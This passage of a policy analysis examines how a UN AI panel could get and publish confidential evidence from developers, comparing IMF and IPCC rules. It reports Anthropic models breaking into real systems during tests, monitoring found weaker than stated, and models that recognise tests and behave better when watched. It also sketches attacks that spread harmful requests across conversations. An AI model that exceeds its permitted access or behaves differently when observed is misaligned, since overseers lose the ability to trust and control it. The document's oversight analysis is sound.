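Incident records can be hard to find even for the company that owns them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did. The search missed some transcripts, including those containing the fourth case, and staff noticed this only while collecting material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found nothing else as serious.

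The outsider's request helped expose a gap in Anthropic's own search. But no outsider could have searched those logs without the company's help, and a panel that accepted the final result would be relying on Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

### Why the finance model does not carry over directly

Nearly all the authorities on the IMF's required list now share confidential bank data, although the treaty does not oblige them to. Supervisors had already used their own legal powers to collect the data, so the IMF needed only permission to see files that a public agency held. The IMF's record may therefore offer limited encouragement to a panel with no legal powers.

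In AI, the first step is often voluntary as well. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the control of AI, including no statutory powers to access models, no independent verification of safety claims and no mandatory incident reporting. A British minister who wanted to help the UN panel could therefore pass on little beyond what developers had agreed to provide.

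Bank supervisors also collect the same figures from every bank, in the same format. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and set their own danger thresholds. If one developer reports that its model failed 2 per cent of safety tests and another reports 6 per cent, the second may have written harder tests. A panel could receive every file from both companies and still be unable to compare their results.

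### What governments can obtain and pass on

A minister said in a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that AISI tests the world's most capable models before release and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. The Mythos 5 test shows that such access can be generous, since AISI had the model without its normal hacking safeguards and published its own account of what went wrong. But a developer that fell out with AISI could presumably refuse to provide its next model.

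AISI's agreements with each developer probably determine what it may share, and no published rule appears to entitle the UN panel to AISI's confidential results. AISI could more easily help with methods. The minister said AISI would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and common standards would make results from different countries easier to compare.

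The EU has stronger powers, which are the closest AI equivalent to a bank supervisor's. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, it can demand documents from the models' developers (Article 91) and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model, with access that may extend to source code (Article 92). Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents (Article 55).

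Passing the evidence on to the UN panel is harder, because Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It allows the Commission to share such information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements, but the panel is not a country's regulator. The AI Office could probably give the panel general conclusions. It would probably need the developer's agreement or a change in the law to hand over the underlying files.

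### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

The work of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, is probably the nearest thing in AI to an FSAP. Its staff have read confidential Anthropic material several times and published their own judgements. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with Anthropic staff. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

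In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which identifies one of the models it covers only as "Model 2". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the part about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They had the internal version of the report, including examples withheld from the public, but not the underlying records. This put them in a similar position to an IMF team that has to rely on national authorities' own stress test.

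Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of safeguards or training. After seeing the withheld examples, the reviewers also believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

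The confidential examples therefore seem to have changed METR's view of the safeguards more than its overall rating. That still matters, because the risk may stay low when a more capable model arrives if monitoring is keeping it low now, but could rise if it is low because current models are limited.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented but kept all their conclusions. They could tell the public that the hidden examples made the monitoring look worse, but readers who have not seen the examples cannot judge how much worse.

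### More access, more redaction

In October Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

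The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic redacted far more than it had from the October review, perhaps because a competitor would gain more from learning how the company speeds up its research than from learning about its monitoring.

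The private version of the August risk report also shows how a true public statement can leave readers with the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. That wording would have been equally true of a factor of 1.3. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought a higher figure plausible, but considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

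METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

With this kind of access, the public has to trust the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards cannot rest on evaluators' opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Her objection is harder to answer in AI than in finance. Two economists with the same bank data and the same equations should calculate nearly the same capital ratio. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator could have read it differently.

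### Four routes to a panel

The panel could try to get evidence in four ways:

| Route | What the panel could get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National institutes | Findings from tests before release | Institutes may not be free to share them |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Potentially anything, including internal documents | A developer can refuse, set limits or leave |
| Tests that developers run to the panel's design | Comparable results, even for unreleased models | The developer controls the test |
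| Access required by law | Regular evidence from every developer covered | No current law gives it to an international panel |

National institutes could help soonest, because they already have the staff and the contacts. But the United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. So the panel would depend on a handful of governments, and its evidence would cover the subjects those governments had chosen to test.

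Voluntary agreements can give evaluators more access to a company's internal information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. So competitors will sometimes share confidential information with the same evaluator. But all four companies are American, and a developer with a serious problem has the most reason to decline to take part.

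Under the third route, the panel would write the tasks and the scoring program, and each developer would run them on its own models and return the results. An IMF team does something similar when it has officials run its code on data that stays with them. Developers could keep their models to themselves, and the panel would have results from the same test for every company. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

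The developer could misreport results, but a national institute could catch this by rerunning a random sample of tasks. If 10 per cent of the reported results were false and the institute reran 30 tasks, the chance that the sample would include at least one false result is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. The institute would need to run each task several times, since a model may pass once and fail the next time.

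Reruns would not catch a developer that had trained its model on the panel's tasks. The panel would have to keep some tasks secret until the day of the test and replace them often. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, and a rerun would have the same flaw. Even so, this approach is probably the best one to try first, because companies would have to reveal results rather than methods. It would do little to uncover incidents, because someone has to read the logs to find them.

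### Proposals for evaluators inside companies

A law could let someone read those logs whether or not the developer agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

Members of the US Congress have also drafted bills, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three of them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would also create a regulator and set up evaluations. None of the three was law as of 4 December 2026.

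For now, evaluators work inside companies by invitation. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It said it was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its present form, American officials would hold the kind of evidence about AI developers that bank supervisors hold about banks. The UN panel would still need the US government's permission to see it, much as an IMF team needs a supervisor's. The law would also yield little evidence about companies that develop their models in China.

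### Objections to sharing, and some replies

Developers fear that a panel would leak their trade secrets to competitors. When the Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on research speed, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She argued that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

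The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He argued that material can be given to a committee in confidence even when there is a good reason to keep it from the public, and he asked for the report on those terms by 11 December. IMF teams receive bank data on the same principle, which supports his argument.

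A better training method could help a competitor for years, probably longer than most bank data stay sensitive. A panel of 40 people, some with backgrounds in private companies, is poorly suited to keeping such a method secret. The panel could usually do without it, since it needs to know whether research has doubled in speed much more than it needs to know how. Incident records and failure rates would help a competitor less, so developers have a weaker commercial case for withholding them.

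AI companies have a better case for withholding evidence on security grounds. Anthropic warns that some safety information could help malicious actors, and a file of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would show people how to misuse it. The panel could instead ask how often the safeguards fail and have a national institute confirm the figure. The panel should also be wary of testing dangerous models itself. Even AISI, a specialist body, affected outsiders when it tested Mythos 5, partly because the test allowed internet access, which was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time. AISI has since changed that practice.

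National rivalry may be the hardest obstacle. The panel has two members each from the United States and China and one from Russia. Companies in the first two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and neither government is likely to let the other's citizens read its companies' internal files. Each country's institute could run the panel's tests at home and report the results in a common format, but the panel would have to trust institutes that answer to rival governments. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the panel could ask an institute in a third country to check the results, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model, but this would not help with unreleased models.

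A panel that depends on developers for evidence might also become reluctant to criticise them. Many IMF mission chiefs have felt similar pressure, even with governments that must accept regular reviews. METR's experience is more reassuring. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. But this is only one evaluator and one company, and Anthropic may value a critic more than other developers would.

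Money from AI developers could also compromise the panel. The UN General Assembly encouraged private companies, among others, to support the panel with voluntary contributions, which must be made public. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The panel could apply the same standard by refusing money from any developer whose models it assesses.

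## Setting publication terms for an AI science panel

A panel that persuaded developers to give it access to their files would still need to agree with them on what it could publish. The FSAP has one set of terms for this, but no published proposal appears to recommend those terms for AI.

### Proposals that borrow from finance

*Technoprudentialism* (2023), by the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, came closest to naming the IMF as a model. It called for AI institutions that would identify risks to the whole system early without stifling innovation, under a mandate like that of the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board (an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators). The comparison concerns the purpose of these bodies, not FSAPs or consent. Eurasia Group also proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, but its model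 for scientific assessment was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

In *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, Maas and Villalobos (2023) list the IMF and the World Bank among the examples that AI scholars have rarely explored. They were interested in how the two influence governments through loan conditions, which an AI panel would not have. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI*, written after the IMF's 2025 annual meetings, suggests a "Bretton Woods for algorithms", named after the 1944 conference that founded the IMF, but this is a call for common rules more than a design for assessments.

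Other proposals borrow from bank regulation. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis. Developers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, and riskier models would need stronger safeguards. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes supervision by contract. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies the anti-money-laundering regime as the closest of three precedents for governing AI models in use. Under that regime, countries evaluate one another through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

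The comparisons with FSAP rules below are therefore original analysis and don't describe an existing proposal. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) warns against copying any existing institution whole, which is a good reason to consider the IMF's rules one at a time.

### Whose consent would count

The IMF needs a country's consent to publish its FSSA, even though many of the findings are about the country's banks. To disclose a confidential fact, the IMF needs consent from whoever supplied it, which under its 2026 guidance can be someone other than the government. An AI panel could similarly let developers decide whether it may disclose confidential information they supplied, without letting them block its findings.

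If the panel assessed how well a government oversees AI, that government would be in the same position as a country in an IMF assessment. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping similarly monitor whether jurisdictions adopt good rules. But a study of safeguards at particular developers produces findings about companies, and a home government with a veto over publication could use it to protect a national champion. It may also be unclear which government should have the veto. Google DeepMind, for instance, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

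Governments have good reason to keep some security details out of print. The IMF lets a country request deletions from a report on another country but does not let it stop the report. An AI developer's home government could have the same limited right.

For reports on several developers, a panel would do better to follow the IMF's rule for its *World Economic Outlook* than its rule for "cluster" reports. The IMF publishes the *Outlook*, which discusses many countries, on the Executive Board's decision alone, but a cluster report on a few selected countries needs consent from all of them. Countries consented to the publication of 86 per cent of FSSAs in 2014–22. If each of five developers were as likely to consent and decided independently, a report that needed consent from all five would be published only 47 per cent of the time (0.86⁵).

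### Does access require a veto?

Developers might refuse access to a panel whose findings they could not block. The argument for a veto has four premises:

1. The panel needs evidence that only developers hold.
2. Developers are free to withhold it.
3. They will withhold it unless they can stop the panel from publishing its findings.
4. The public gains more from a panel that sees the evidence and sometimes stays silent than from one that never sees it.

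The first is true of internal models and incident logs, but less so of released products, which outsiders can test. The second is mostly true today, though the law is changing in places. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that an Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but this would not directly give an international panel anything.

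The third premise is the weakest. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report but did not, and in October it gave up any veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Anthropic insisted on redacting much of METR's evidence, which suggests that it cares more about protecting details than about controlling conclusions. But these companies chose to cooperate, and a company with a serious problem might well demand a veto.

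Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what the developer suppresses. If the developer blocks only unfavorable findings, readers may end up more confident than they would be without a panel. Access under a veto would still have some use, because the panel's private advice could lead the developer to fix a fault. Together, the premises make a better case for letting developers redact secrets than for letting them veto reports.

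The IMF's need for consent does less harm than it might because countries belong to the IMF, deal with it for decades and notice what other countries do. AI developers face only partly similar pressures.

**Membership** is the hardest to reproduce. IMF members have accepted a treaty, elect the directors and may one day need a loan. *Who Can Say No?* describes a private example, the New York clearing house, which supervised its member banks by agreement before the Federal Reserve existed. Rumours about a bank could prompt an inspection, the results became public, and a bank that did badly could lose its membership, at least for a time. Expulsion mattered because banks used the clearing house to settle payments. An AI panel has nothing similar to expel a developer from, although governments could create something by buying AI services only from developers that cooperate.

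**Repeated dealings** are easier to find, because developers release models far more often than countries have FSAPs. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company agreed to two extra visits to clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts. According to Charnock and colleagues, this extended the on-site work from two days to six. The expectation of another review gives a developer a reason to be helpful, but it also gives the panel a reason to be lenient.

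Peer pressure might work well on the biggest AI companies because there are so few of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international governance can focus on five to ten of these companies, so everyone would notice if one refused. The series of commitments from chief executives is consistent with peer pressure, but the executives may all have been reacting to the same incidents. American companies' promises may also have little effect on developers in China.

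### One failure among five developers

Suppose a panel tests the safeguards of five hypothetical developers, trying 200 ways to get round them at each. It succeeds in 2, 3, 4 and 3 per cent of attempts at Developers A to D, and in 38 per cent at Developer E. E's safeguards fail when a user spreads a harmful request over several conversations in a particular pattern. E objects to publishing the report because it would help attackers and damage E's business.

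| Rule | What readers learn about E | What they learn about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Nothing, perhaps not even that the panel tested it | Attacks on four developers succeed 3 per cent of the time on average |
| Consent by non-objection, with public notice of refusal | That it refused publication | The same 3 per cent, and that one result is missing |
| Redaction only under fixed tests | The 38 per cent and the general kind of failure, but not the pattern | Attacks on five developers succeed 10 per cent of the time on average |
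| Publication decided by the panel | Whatever the panel thinks it safe to release | Probably the same 10 per cent |

If publication requires explicit consent, E can prevent it simply by not answering the panel's letter. The public record will then show only the four developers with good safeguards.

The notice of refusal is evidence of a serious failure, but its strength depends on why developers refuse. Suppose one developer in five has a serious failure, and 80 per cent of those developers refuse publication, as do 10 per cent of the others. A reader who sees a refusal should put the chance of a serious failure at (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 67 per cent. If 40 per cent of the others refuse instead, because they worry about trade secrets, the figure drops to 33 per cent. The notice is therefore stronger evidence when few developers without a serious failure refuse, but readers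 still can't learn from it what went wrong.

The panel applies fixed tests to E's two objections. It removes the pattern, which would help attackers, but keeps the failure rate, because damage to E's business is not a ground for redaction.

If the panel decides everything itself, readers depend on its judgement and its willingness to resist pressure. It might publish too much, or give in to E after a threat to sue. E might also refuse to take part the following year, as it might under fixed tests, and the public would lose the chance to find out whether E had repaired its safeguards. But under explicit consent E could keep the second result private too, so the veto would secure only the panel's chance to advise E in private.

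### Why leaving out the name would not help much

The panel might try to satisfy E by reporting that "one of five developers" had a serious failure. An outsider who knows nothing else would give each company a one in five chance of having failed. Developers A to D know their own results, so each can narrow the candidates to four. They also have a strong reason to say publicly that they passed, since customers would otherwise suspect them. Once all four have done so, everyone knows that E failed.

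Averages would expose E even faster. If the panel publishes the 10 per cent average and the other four release their own figures, a reader can multiply 10 by five, subtract 2, 3, 4 and 3, and get E's exact figure of 38 per cent. Publishing the median of 3 per cent instead would protect E, but only by concealing the failure as well.

The IMF could keep a weak Austrian bank anonymous among more than 150 others. An AI panel could not offer developers the same anonymity, because there are only five to ten leading ones in the world. The panel should assume that readers will identify any developer it describes, and decide on that basis whether to publish.

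### Six clauses for a panel to write

The draft terms below follow from the five-developer case. They let a developer protect details but not suppress a finding.

| Clause | Draft term | Relation to the FSAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | The developer has 14 days to request redactions. The panel publishes after 28 days, leaving out only the words still in dispute | Borrows the two periods but not the right to refuse |
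| Grounds for redaction | Only non-public details that would help someone misuse a model or reveal a valuable trade secret. Failure rates and conclusions stay in | Borrows the idea of fixed tests but replaces the tests |
| Right of reply | The developer may publish a statement with the report, and must answer each recommendation within 60 days | Borrows the statement and adds the duty to answer |
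| Arbiter | Three independent arbiters rule on disputed redactions within ten days and publish their reasons | Departs from appeals to management and the Executive Board |
| Refused evidence | The report lists each kind of evidence that the panel requested and did not get, with the developer's reason | Extends the factual statement from withheld reports to withheld data |
| Urgent warnings | The panel may warn governments at once without the developer's consent, and tells the developer at the same time | Departs from reporting first to the party under review |

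The IMF settles requests for changes before it publishes, so one disputed sentence can hold up a whole FSSA. Under the draft deadlines, a developer would gain nothing by prolonging an argument, because the rest of the report would be published anyway. If the arbiters later rejected the redaction, the panel would restore the redacted text. Even 28 days is a long time in AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* measures changes in AI capabilities over weeks to a few quarters, which Mehta contrasts with the multi-year cycles of banking. The panel should therefore state exactly which version of a model it tested.

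The **grounds for redaction** have to differ from the IMF's because the danger is different. A warning about a weak bank can start a run that makes it fail. E might lose customers if its weak safeguards became known, but the safeguards would not become any weaker. Harm could come from publishing an attack that readers can copy, and that danger mostly disappears once E has repaired the fault. Redactions on this ground should therefore expire, perhaps 90 days after the repair. The IMF has a weaker version of this rule. When a country consents to publication after a long delay, staff may check whether the deletions they approved earlier still meet the tests.

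Readers should also know where information has been removed. The IMF prints the same general notice whether or not it has deleted anything. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions, and a panel could add such a statement with little effort.

A **right of reply** is the easiest rule to borrow, since a separate statement lets the developer respond without changing the panel's text. Following a proposal by Charnock and colleagues, the developer would also have to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and later progress reports. If the developer points out a real mistake, the panel should correct it openly. METR did something similar in May 2026, when it published the original and updated versions of a review of Anthropic's work, with an appendix on the differences. The IMF instead corrects the text before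 publication.

The IMF can send disputes to its Board as a last resort because members have accepted the Board's authority and have votes there. The UN panel has no such board, and the General Assembly is not equipped to rule on a paragraph about safeguards in ten days. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement as a model of clear rules and transparent procedure, but that system settles disputes between governments, so a developer could not use it. A proposal by Gutierrez, which Maas and Villalobos describe in *International AI Institutions*, fits better because its arbitration board would hear complaints from developers as well as states. The arbiters would need to see the disputed text, take no money from developers, and be appointed before any dispute begins so that the parties don't first argue about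 who should judge.

Publishing a list of **refused evidence** would go further than the FSAP, in which the IMF leaves each team to describe the gaps in its data. Those gaps can be large in AI. Charnock and colleagues note that METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data when they investigated the OpenAI incident. Charnock and colleagues also want developers that deny a request to give the evaluator their specific reason, which the panel could then print. A detailed list might reveal a secret, such as the existence of an unannounced model, so the panel would have to name broad categories ("logs from internal use") instead of individual files.

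**Urgent warnings** have no close FSAP precedent. An FSAP team that finds a failing bank tells the supervisor, which can order the bank to act. An AI panel may find that nobody has this power over the developer, and the developer may want the problem kept quiet. Charnock and colleagues would take a serious concern to a senior employee, then to the company's board or another oversight body, and to the government if these fail. That order makes sense for a slow problem but could waste days if attackers were already using the fault.

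*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* suggests the World Health Organization's emergency committee as a model for a rapid response by several countries. The panel could play a much smaller part, sending a short warning that omits the method of attack and leaving governments to decide what to do. The clearinghouse that Mehta proposes would help by passing each report to a group that already has a plan for that type of threat. To discourage false alarms, the panel could require most of a small duty group to agree before sending a warning, and publish the warning once the danger had passed so that outsiders could judge whether it was justified.

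### The case against borrowing from the IMF

A critic could accept all these clauses and still object that a scientific panel should not use secret evidence. Scientists persuade one another by showing their data so that sceptics can repeat the work. The IMF can ask readers to trust its staff because it is a permanent institution with a long record and a Board that reads the full report. The UN panel is too new to have such a record. If it claims that E's safeguards fail 38 per cent of the time but cannot show the attempts, E can deny the claim, and readers would have to decide which of them to believe.

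Requiring consent can also bias the record, as the five developers show. Under the draft terms, a developer cannot veto findings but can still refuse to share its files. The companies with the worst safeguards may be the ones that refuse the panel access, and no publication clause can correct for that. The list of refused evidence would at least show readers which companies refused.

A third objection is that the IMF's process is too slow. The IMF expects required assessments every five or ten years. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment of AI developers, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would mean at least 20 reports in one five-year FSAP cycle. They argue that reviews with gaps between them cannot give lasting assurance, because developers keep introducing new models internally and giving them more tools. This argument is decisive against the IMF's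 timetable, but the IMF's rules on redaction and reply would work just as well for a quarterly report.

The argument for using confidential evidence is that a panel would miss important facts without it. Outsiders might have found E's fault, since anyone can test a released product. But they could not have found it in a model that E used only internally, or learned that E's staff had known about it for months. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, whose work *International AI Institutions* covers, a panel on digital technology would have a far harder task than climate scientists do because data is restricted. If a panel used only public sources, readers could check its whole report, but the report might omit the most capable models.

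### How the IPCC handles evidence and approval

The IPCC is the usual model for an AI panel, and its rules are almost the reverse of the IMF's. Its authors assess existing literature and give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may cite other material, such as government or company reports, only if they have judged its quality and reviewers can obtain a copy, so they could not cite a file that only they had seen.

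Governments cannot veto that evidence, but they approve the wording of the short summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists who wrote the summary attend the approval meeting and can object to any change that does not match the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters themselves as a whole rather than line by line.

| | IPCC | FSAP | Draft terms for an AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
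| Can it rely on confidential evidence? | No | Yes | Yes, if it labels the findings |
| Can governments negotiate the wording? | Yes, in the summary | No, in the FSSA | No |
| Can one party under review stop publication? | No | Yes | No |

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss a sentence it has accepted. But it would work badly for findings about named companies. E's home government could withhold approval until "E's safeguards failed in 38 per cent of attempts" was changed to "the strength of safeguards varies between developers". The UN does not currently approve its AI panel's findings, and the panel would lose independence if it adopted the IPCC's approval process.

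The case for the IPCC's evidence rule is stronger, but the rule depends on conditions that AI lacks. Public bodies measure the climate and publish the results, whereas companies own most of the comparable measurements in AI and may replace a model before a paper about it has passed peer review. Roberts, whose criticism also appears in *International AI Institutions*, points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC.

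A panel could keep much of the benefit of the IPCC's rule by dividing its report in two. The first part would rest only on evidence anyone can obtain. The second would contain findings from confidential files, each with a note on who had seen the evidence, what the developer had redacted and how confident the panel was. When a redaction expired, the panel would publish the tests and results behind the finding and move the finding to the first part. Readers who do not trust secret evidence could ignore the second part and still have a complete scientific report.
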